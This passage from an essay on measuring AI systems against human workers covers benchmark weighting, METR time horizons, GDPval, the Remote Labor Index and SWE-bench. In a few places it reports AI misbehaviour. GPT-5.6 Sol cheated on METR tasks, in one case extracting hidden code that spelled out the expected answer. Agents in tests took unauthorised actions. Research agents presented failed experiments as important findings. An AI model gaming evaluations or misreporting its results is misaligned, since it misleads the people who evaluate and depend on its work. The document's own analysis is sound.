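On OpenLLM, which combines six very different tasks and has a diversity of 0.82, the order of 54% of pairs of models could be reversed. On GLUE, which has a diversity of 0.16, only 11% could be reversed. Across the benchmarks, sensitivity rose almost linearly with diversity, with a correlation of 0.96.

For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and looked for weaker ones that, if included, would most change the order at the top. On more than half of these benchmarks, they could move some top model by at least half the length of the list. The correlation with diversity was lower, at 0.61, perhaps because they had to estimate some missing scores.

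An algorithm searched for these worst cases, so ordinary additions to a leaderboard will usually do less damage. The comparison also includes two artificial benchmarks, one with random scores and one that repeats a single task, and these extremes probably strengthen the correlations. Still, the trade-off between variety and stability is hard to avoid. A benchmark that repeats one task a hundred times gives a perfectly stable ranking, but it can't show whether a machine is useful for anything else. Ana's work is varied, so a test that covers all of it will produce a less stable ranking than a test of translation alone.

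### When the rankings agree enough

Arrow's theorem requires a method to handle every possible set of rankings, but real results may never include the sets that cause problems. Gordienko and colleagues looked for patterns in the rankings under which majority rule always gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions.

One such pattern is single-peakedness. It holds if the workers can be placed in a line so that, on every task, they rank lower the further they are from the best worker in either direction. Suppose Q is quick and literal, Ana is slow and careful, and P is in between. The ranking might be Q, P, Ana for bulk leaflets and Ana, P, Q for letters to bereaved families. As long as P is never last, an odd number of tasks can't produce a cycle. The hospital's rankings didn't fit this pattern, because each of the three workers came last on one task.

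Another pattern is group separability, in which any set of workers can be divided into two groups so that, on each task, everyone in one group ranks above everyone in the other. Which group ranks higher may differ between tasks. This pattern also requires an odd number of tasks. The last pattern is near-consensus, in which the rankings on any two tasks differ in the order of at most one pair of workers.

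Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures on MMLU, again with measures as the voters. For 46.5% of the combinations, at least one of the patterns held in all 57 subjects. Even where the patterns failed, majority rule often gave a consistent ranking. It did so in 94% of individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

The result depended heavily on how similar the measures were. With three measures of accuracy, majority rule was always consistent. With one measure each of accuracy, speed and length, it was consistent in 81% of cases. Each comparison also involved few models, and the patterns became rarer as the number of models grew.

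Another collection, OpenML, was less orderly. Only four of its 80 datasets fitted one of the patterns, though 40 gave a consistent ranking. On another 21, one model beat all the others, but the rest of the ranking contained a cycle. That would be enough for a hospital that wanted only the best worker.

None of this shows how often cycles would arise among people and programs ranked on a varied set of jobs. The OpenML results and the mixed measures on MMLU are probably a better guide than the accuracy measures, which largely repeat one another.

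If there is no overall winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend finding the smallest group of models whose members each beat every model outside it, then choosing within that group based on the user's needs. This shortened the list on 18 of the remaining 19 OpenML datasets. The method wouldn't help the hospital with its original three tasks, because Ana, P and Q would all be on the shortlist. To choose among them, the hospital has to decide whether it cares most about translations, worried families or new colleagues.

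## Which tasks should count, and for how much?

The hospital starts weighting Ana's tasks as soon as it writes them down. A task it leaves out gets no weight. If the list has three entries (translating sheets, calming families and training colleagues), calming families is a third of the list. If someone splits calming families into telephone calls, bedside visits and letters, the list grows to five entries and the same work becomes three fifths of it.

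Averages from real work depend on the mix of tasks in the same way. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models. If four fifths of a team's tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing this software, the agents would succeed at 68% of them. If the proportions were reversed, they would succeed at 36%.

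### Four ways to weight a job

Suppose Ana has ten tasks that fill a 40-hour week, and a program matches her on eight of them, all routine written jobs that take her 16 hours in total. The other two, interpreting at the bedside and finding out what doctors meant by unclear instructions, take 24 hours. If the hospital bought the work separately, it would pay $25 an hour for the routine jobs and $50 an hour for the other two. The head nurse divides 100 points among the ten tasks, thinking about what would harm patients, and gives the eight routine ones 15 points in total.

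| Weighting | Share of Ana's job that the program covers |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 80% |
| Working time | 40% |
| Wages | 25% |
| The head nurse's priorities | 15% |

Counting tasks is the easiest method, but weighting them by working time is harder to manipulate and shows how many of Ana's hours the program could take over. However, time-consuming work isn't always important. Ana may spend five hours a week formatting leaflets and two minutes on the call that reveals a wrong dose for a child.

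Wages depend on how rare a skill is as well as on how much the work matters. Many people can clean a ward, so cleaners earn little, even though the ward would have to close without them. Ana also gets one salary for all her tasks, so somebody has to estimate what each task would cost on its own.

The head nurse's points come closest to Christiano's phrase "the tasks we care most about". But the finance office and the patients may care about other tasks, so the hospital should settle the priorities before the test, as it would a non-inferiority margin. If it only wants to know how many hours of work it could save, it should weight the tasks by working time instead.

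The hospital often doesn't need exact weights. In the earlier example, the program scored 95 for translating, 40 for calming families and 70 for training, while Ana scored 80, 70 and 60. The program is 15 points ahead on translating and 10 ahead on training, but 30 behind on calming families. The program has the higher average if calming families gets less than a quarter of the weight, and Ana does if it gets more than a third, no matter how the hospital divides the rest. The split between the other two tasks affects the result only if calming families gets between a quarter and a third.

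### Tasks that the job can't do without

Weighted averages don't make sense if the job is impossible without one of the tasks. Suppose Ana is the only person at the hospital who can interpret when a patient has to consent to surgery. A program that can't do this can't replace her, even if it can do 80% of her tasks, which take up 40% of her time.

The machine could still save work if the hospital kept a person for the two remaining tasks. If a translator came in for 24 hours a week instead of 40, the hospital would save 16 hours. But if emergencies can happen at any time, she may have to be in the building for all 40 hours, and the hospital would save nothing unless it had other work for her. Whether a task is indispensable therefore depends on how cheaply the hospital can get it done some other way.

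Steps within a task can be indispensable too. Suppose a discharge takes 20 steps, from reading the doctor's note to confirming that the patient has the right sheet, and a mistake at any step spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, a program that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of discharges without a mistake. If Ana gets each step right 98% of the time, she completes about 67%. The program is three points behind her on each step, which is within a five-point margin, but 31 points behind on the whole discharge. To complete 95% of discharges correctly, it would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

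These figures, like the earlier ones for 44 occupations, assume independence. If all the program's mistakes fell on the same 5% of patients, it would complete 95% of discharges. Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely for models that answered without first reasoning at length. The model Qwen3 stayed relatively stable over 100 turns when it reasoned at length first.

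A program that notices its mistakes can also fix them. If it fixed four out of five, its reliability on each step would rise from 95% to 99%, and it would complete 82% of discharges. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that asking a model to reconsider can also spoil correct answers, so evaluators should count both the errors it fixes and the errors it introduces.

### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

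Instead of listing jobs, evaluators can list the mental abilities that people use in all of them. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on ability tests. Each ability contributes up to 10% to a total "AGI score":

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
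|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability on this list, but their totals depend on the weights. If each ability's weight could range from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's total could be anywhere from 44% to 71%. Merging the two kinds of long-term memory into one ability and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 61% with the same answers.

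The skills within each ability are also weighted. Planning a sequence of actions counts for 1% of the total, the same as moving a pointer quickly and accurately. A tester might measure pointer skill by asking for as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. Someone choosing a conference organiser would give planning much more weight than pointer skill.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. The psychological theory supports the list of abilities much better than the weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that the list is hard to narrow after a system has done badly on part of it, because the theory came first. But the paper treats the weights, and the way people adapt the tests to machines, as separate choices.

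In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weights treat very different failures alike. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing memories gets nine points from the two abilities, and so does a system that scores 90% on knowledge and zero on speed. Reynolds thinks the first system lacks something essential to general intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the arithmetic mean itself, because it can hide the complete absence of an ability.

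Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit the whole, which fits poorly with adding up scores for each part. They also warn that a system could score 90% and still have "amnesia", and recommend publishing all ten results along with the total.

A missing ability doesn't always make a program less useful. A program that can't store memories can reread its notes every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" that hide a weakness, which is fair when measuring mental abilities. Under the substitution definition, however, a workaround is a legitimate way to convert a project if it is cheap enough. For example, a hospital could include its list of abbreviations in every request to a translation program. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this approach is costly and fails when a task depends on days or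 weeks of accumulated context, so it would suit translating discharge sheets better than training a colleague over several months. They also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

### Human time as a common scale

Another way to avoid explicit weights is to measure every task in the same unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used the time that people need. They worked with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon in four steps:

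1. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, attempt a task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. The model attempts the same task, usually six times. A scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR repeats this for many tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
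4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The horizon describes how long the tasks take people. When models complete a task, they usually work several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for the curve. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time, then

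log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. METR chooses α and β for each model to make the curve fit its results as closely as possible. Each doubling of the human time lowers the left side by β. When the chance of success is 50%, the odds are even and their logarithm is 0, so the horizon is the time *t* at which log₂ *t* = α ÷ β.

On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. These two points determine the whole curve relating the model's success rate to the time a task takes a human. From the 80% point to the 50% point, the human time doubles about 3.4 times and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third.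 The curve therefore predicts success on 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

The gap between the two horizons is wider than it would be if every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. In that case, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. It was actually less than a third of that, probably because some short tasks were hard for the model for reasons unrelated to their length. METR found something similar with GPT-5. On tasks near its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in which group could get much more from GPT-5 than a 50% success rate suggests.

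The AI critic Gary Marcus objects to the choice of 50%. He argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability is the main problem with such models, and that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address it. A hospital wouldn't keep a translator who failed half the time. But METR can't simply report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99% would give a horizon of about seven seconds. That is a better reason to doubt the curve at 99% than to distrust the model with a ten-second task.

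A 50% horizon also isn't the point at which a model matches people. METR calculates human times only from successful attempts, so the curve doesn't account for how often people fail. A model with an eight-hour horizon does about as well as the contractors if half of them fail at eight-hour tasks, but much worse if nearly all of them succeed. The contractors are also new to each project, and someone who already knows the project may need much less time, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

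### How the choice of tasks moves the horizon

Even with a common unit, METR's choice of tasks still weights the result. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and removed or revised some of the old ones (METR, 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, mainly because of the new tasks and chance. (METR corrected a further statistical mistake in March.) The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 also fell, from 109 days with the old set to 89 with the new one.

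METR also has to decide how much similar tasks should count. It groups tasks into families and gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1 ÷ √*n*. A family of nine tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting all nine in full and counting the family once, and it rests on a judgment about which work matters.

The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the new set that take people eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest. The longest tasks matter most for judging the newest models, which can do nearly all the shorter ones.

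Equal steps on the scale don't always represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI models and found little difference between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Some kinds of work get no weight because the test leaves them out. METR's tasks were mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program had to be able to score the answers. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that, unlike ordinary work, the tasks involve no cooperation or competition, and few of them have penalties for mistakes or require people to economise on a limited resource. He concludes that the measure is almost worthless for predicting whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.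 That seems too harsh, since these tasks can still show that one model is far better than another at programming. But they are weak evidence of how well a model would handle Ana's telephone calls. METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

Scoring decisions can matter even more than the choice of tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that spelled out the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depended on what METR did with such attempts:

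| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Its usual rule is the most sensible for judging usefulness, because an employer who needs working software gains nothing from an answer obtained by cheating. But the rule may understate what the model could do if it attempted the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks, which is why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

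Even without cheating, the strongest models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon Marcus gives as sixteen hours. METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was about 4 hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

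METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents the new evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The more of a researcher's job consists of such judgments, the more these failures lower the overall verdict.

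METR has also tried money as a common scale. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains, the "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The AI system is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated very roughly that people spent $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, and six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Unlike the time horizon, this measure includes a human comparison, but so far the result covers only one task.

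### An index without a human on it

The Epoch Capabilities Index goes further than METR by using no human unit. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses it to combine benchmarks even when no model has been tested on all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. Nobody can observe the ability directly, so statisticians call it latent and estimate it from the scores. Exam designers use similar methods, known as item-response theory, to compare pupils who sat different tests.

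Suppose a model scores 50% when its ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, 73% when it is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark. Model B scores 88% on it, so B is two units above A. B also scores 50% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty equals B's ability. Model C has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so it is one unit above B and three above A, although A and C have no test in common. Real scores never fit together this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

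These calculations determine only the distances between models. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so somebody has to choose where the scale starts and how large a unit is. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because both fixed points are machines, no score on the index marks human parity, and finding one that does would require testing people.

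In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, 17 points above GPT-5. That gap is nearly as large as the one between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This doesn't mean Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The score also doesn't show whether Astra is more or less capable than an accountant.

The index is better suited to measuring the pace of progress, which doesn't require a human score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

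Some forecasters convert index scores into human units afterwards. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 would mean a horizon about ten times as long. But the rule is based on models and tasks that METR had already tested, so it has all the weaknesses of those tasks, and Naam argues that it greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that models can complete.

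Researchers could instead give people the same benchmarks and place them on the index as if they were another model. They would first have to choose which people to test. A single ability also describes people and machines together rather badly, because what is hard for one is often easy for the other. Suppose a person does much better than a model on picture puzzles and much worse on graduate physics. The model would probably rank above her if the index contained ten physics tests and one set of puzzles, and below her if it contained ten sets of puzzles and one physics test.

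## Do good scores predict accepted and usable work?

A hospital buys a translation program to produce sheets it can hand to patients, so a test score is worth knowing only if it helps predict whether staff could use its translations. Several groups of researchers have checked whether scores predict usable work by giving AI systems professional tasks and asking people in those professions to judge the results.

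### GDPval

OpenAI built a test called GDPval from work that employers pay for (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and concierges. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each.

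Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, the product that the professional made for it, and often some reference files. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a printable guide for colleagues who book accommodation for new members.

OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and used these for its main comparison. A grader from the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked the finished products without being told who or what had made them. Graders could sometimes guess the source anyway, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 judgments per model.

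Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so the professionals won the other 52.4% outright. Some reports in September 2025 gave 49%, but the paper and Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) both give 47.6%.

The graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value of 1 if the model won, ½ for a tie and 0 if it lost, and measured the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their values. Average agreement was 71%, compared with the 56% expected if two graders picked among the three verdicts at random, so a single comparison is unreliable evidence. Averaging nearly 2,000 comparisons helps, but any hasty grading would still make a weak model look closer to the professionals than it is. OpenAI's automated grader agreed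 with the human graders 66% of the time.

Newer models have done much better. The slides for *GDPval* at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, show several models matching or beating professionals in more than 50% of comparisons, and the best model doing so in roughly 74%. Professionals therefore beat the best model in about 26% of comparisons. That model won more often than it lost unless nearly half of the comparisons were ties.

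In the newest result, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compared models with each other rather than with people, using its own version of the GDPval tasks. In September 2026 the company rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Sol's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons with Astra's. Astra's lower rating may be partly because it took about half as many steps per task. OpenAI had described Astra as leading in professional work when it announced the model earlier that month. Neither the rating nor OpenAI's description shows how Astra's work compares with a professional's.

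GDPval measures the quality of a finished product when somebody has explained exactly what to make. Experts rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified. The test leaves out work that depends on communication between people, on a company's own software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge. The model can't ask what the client meant, it gets no comments on a first draft, and nobody has to answer for its mistakes. Task scores like this one also omit side effects, such as the unauthorised actions agents have taken in tests.

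Patwardhan and colleagues tested one of these omissions. They cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. When Ana rings the ward about an abbreviation, she is finding the kind of context that the full requests already include.

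### Losing a comparison and being unusable

A machine's work can be worse than a professional's and still be good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. Their most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In 23% of cases, the new experts thought GPT-5's work was better. They judged it unfit for use in about 29% of cases, including roughly 3% with mistakes that would be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

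If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, then around 17% of all its work was unfit for use and nearly 2% was catastrophic. A hospital would want the same figures for the professionals, who can also make serious mistakes, but the second round of grading covered only GPT-5's losses.

Somebody also has to find the bad 17%, and that takes time. Axios reported that the models could complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than people. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens to that advantage if a professional reviews the model's work and does the task herself whenever it isn't good enough:

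expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's time, *R* is the time to review its work, *w* is its win rate and *H* is the professional's own time. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took about 4½ minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4½ + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with review and rework |
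|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-4o is the fastest of the four models but the only one that makes the professional slower. A model saves time only if its win rate is higher than (*M* + *R*) ÷ *H*, which is about 28% with GPT-5's figures. If a model with a 74% win rate were as fast as GPT-5 and needed the same review, the expected time would fall to about 219 minutes, a little over half of what the professional needs alone.

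The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because a professional can often repair a draft instead of starting again. It also counts all review of the model's work, but under the substitution definition only the review beyond what a colleague's work would usually get matters. But the formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad product. If she misses one that recommends fraud, the harm could outweigh all the time the model ever saved.

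### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of freelance work published in October 2025, a month after GDPval, gave a very different impression of the models of the time. It collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include video games, product designs, architecture and data analysis. Half had taken a person more than 11½ hours, compared with 5 hours for GDPval's public tasks, and the 240 projects had cost more than $140,000 in total.

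An agent received the client's instructions and files and had to deliver the whole project. Trained evaluators then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the work they had ordered. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six.

Both the 2.5% and Claude's 47.6% count work at least as good as the human's, so ties don't explain the gap. The projects behind the 2.5% were longer than GDPval's tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on the longer tasks within GDPval. The projects also included far more design, audio and video, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe earlier tests, including GDPval, as concentrating on software, research and writing. The projects' evaluators knew which work was the freelancer's and used it as the reference, while GDPval's graders compared two unlabelled products.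 The standard may also have differed, because a GDPval grader choosing between two reports could prefer one that she would still have sent back.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence that the evaluators would agree on borderline projects, which will matter more as agents improve. The evaluators were probably still right to reject most of the work.

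The index also estimates how much clients would save across all the projects if they used the cheapest worker who could complete each one. The agent's failures add nothing to the bill in this estimate, because the client uses the freelancer for those projects. But a real client doesn't know in advance which six projects the agent can complete. If checking each of the agent's 240 attempts costs $20, the client spends $4,800 to find six usable ones, which are worth about $3,800 at the average price of $633.

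The index comes closer than GDPval to measuring whether a machine can take over a project, because its standard is whether the client could use the complete result. But it excludes projects that require contact with the client, which most freelancers would consider a large part of the job. Its first results are also for agents from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do a year later.

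### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can compare scores with acceptance more directly, because many already use both. When someone proposes a change to an open-source program (a pull request), automatic tests check whether the program still works. The program's maintainers then read the change and decide whether to merge it into the official version.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed all the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged without changes. All four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting.

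The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the model's work that had passed. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks. The model's work was unacceptable as delivered, but it might still have saved time, depending on how long someone would need to read and understand it first.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with actual maintainers, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source programs. A model passes a problem if its code passes the tests. Four maintainers, who weren't told where the code came from, reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. All but 31 of the pull requests had passed the tests.

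METR also mixed in 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers have different tastes, and they were reviewing old problems without some of their usual tools. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the code that had passed. Some of it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers found that other code broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

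The adjustment is rough because it relies on only 47 human pull requests. The true acceptance rate for people could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score for the model with 34% could be between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty, but it is too small to explain the gap.

A fairer objection is that the models had only one attempt each. A human programmer whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again, and METR thinks that better instructions and a chance to revise could fix many of the problems. So the study measures whether maintainers could use the code without further work. It shows that people would have to do more to get good code from the models than the scores suggested, but not that a project using them would end up with worse code.

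### Tests that reject good code

The same benchmark could also make models look worse than they were. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop using it. OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected working code.

OpenAI audited 138 problems and found about 82 bad ones, which is 16% of the full 500 and more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated. The audit doesn't show that most of the benchmark was faulty, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that the models had failed. But if 16% of the problems reject correct answers, a model that can solve everything may score 84%, and a reader will conclude that it fails at one task in six.

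METR had also looked for this kind of error and found very little. Its maintainers reviewed rejected code for 27 problems and thought the tests had turned down a valid solution for only one of them. Both findings can be right, because METR asked whether a maintainer would merge a given piece of code, which may have had other faults, while OpenAI asked whether a problem's tests would reject a correct solution. METR's sample was also small, and it included older models that were more likely to fail because their code was wrong.

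OpenAI also found a fault that raises scores. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human solution to some of the problems, which suggests that those solutions were in the models' training data. A model might therefore fail one problem because of a bad test and pass another because it had memorized the solution. These errors don't reliably cancel out, so nobody can correct a score by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

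OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Leading models' scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark for faults as well.

### Research without an answer key

Some work, such as open-ended research, has no tests to pass. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could take over a research project from start to finish. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. For each question, the agent had six days, internet access, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

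The agents wrote and ran all the software without human help. On a scale of 1 to 6, their papers received a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers thought the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents began with sensible ideas, much like those of the original researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious plans within ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts noticed later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

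The agents would have scored well on a benchmark that graded each program they wrote. But they lacked the judgment to see that an approach had failed, or that a result was too weak to publish. A well-motivated researcher with time and money left would have tried something else.

The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on the question, while the agents had six days, and Kirgis and colleagues didn't ask any human researcher to try it in the same time. Two papers is also a very small sample. A second run of one project, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running it, produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and tools probably didn't cause them. The models were only a few months old, so these results are much better evidence about current systems than the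 first Remote Labor Index results.

Blind review would have removed the graders' bias, and AI-written papers have passed it. Kirgis and colleagues mention that one of three submitted to a conference workshop in 2025 scored above the acceptance threshold. But they distrust blind review because it depends so much on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can exploit this by submitting many papers and announcing only the successes. If a mediocre paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten such papers will be accepted.

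### When people accept work without reading it

Acceptance is good evidence of quality only if somebody reviewed the work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI's help. Most were closed without explicit review. Pull requests from people with little responsibility for the program went through faster and with less scrutiny than work from its core developers. A high acceptance rate in such a project could mean that the code is good or that nobody is checking it.

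When people do review AI-generated code, it takes them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this process inside one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their productivity with AI within a year, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the developers were mainly using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the latest models available were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

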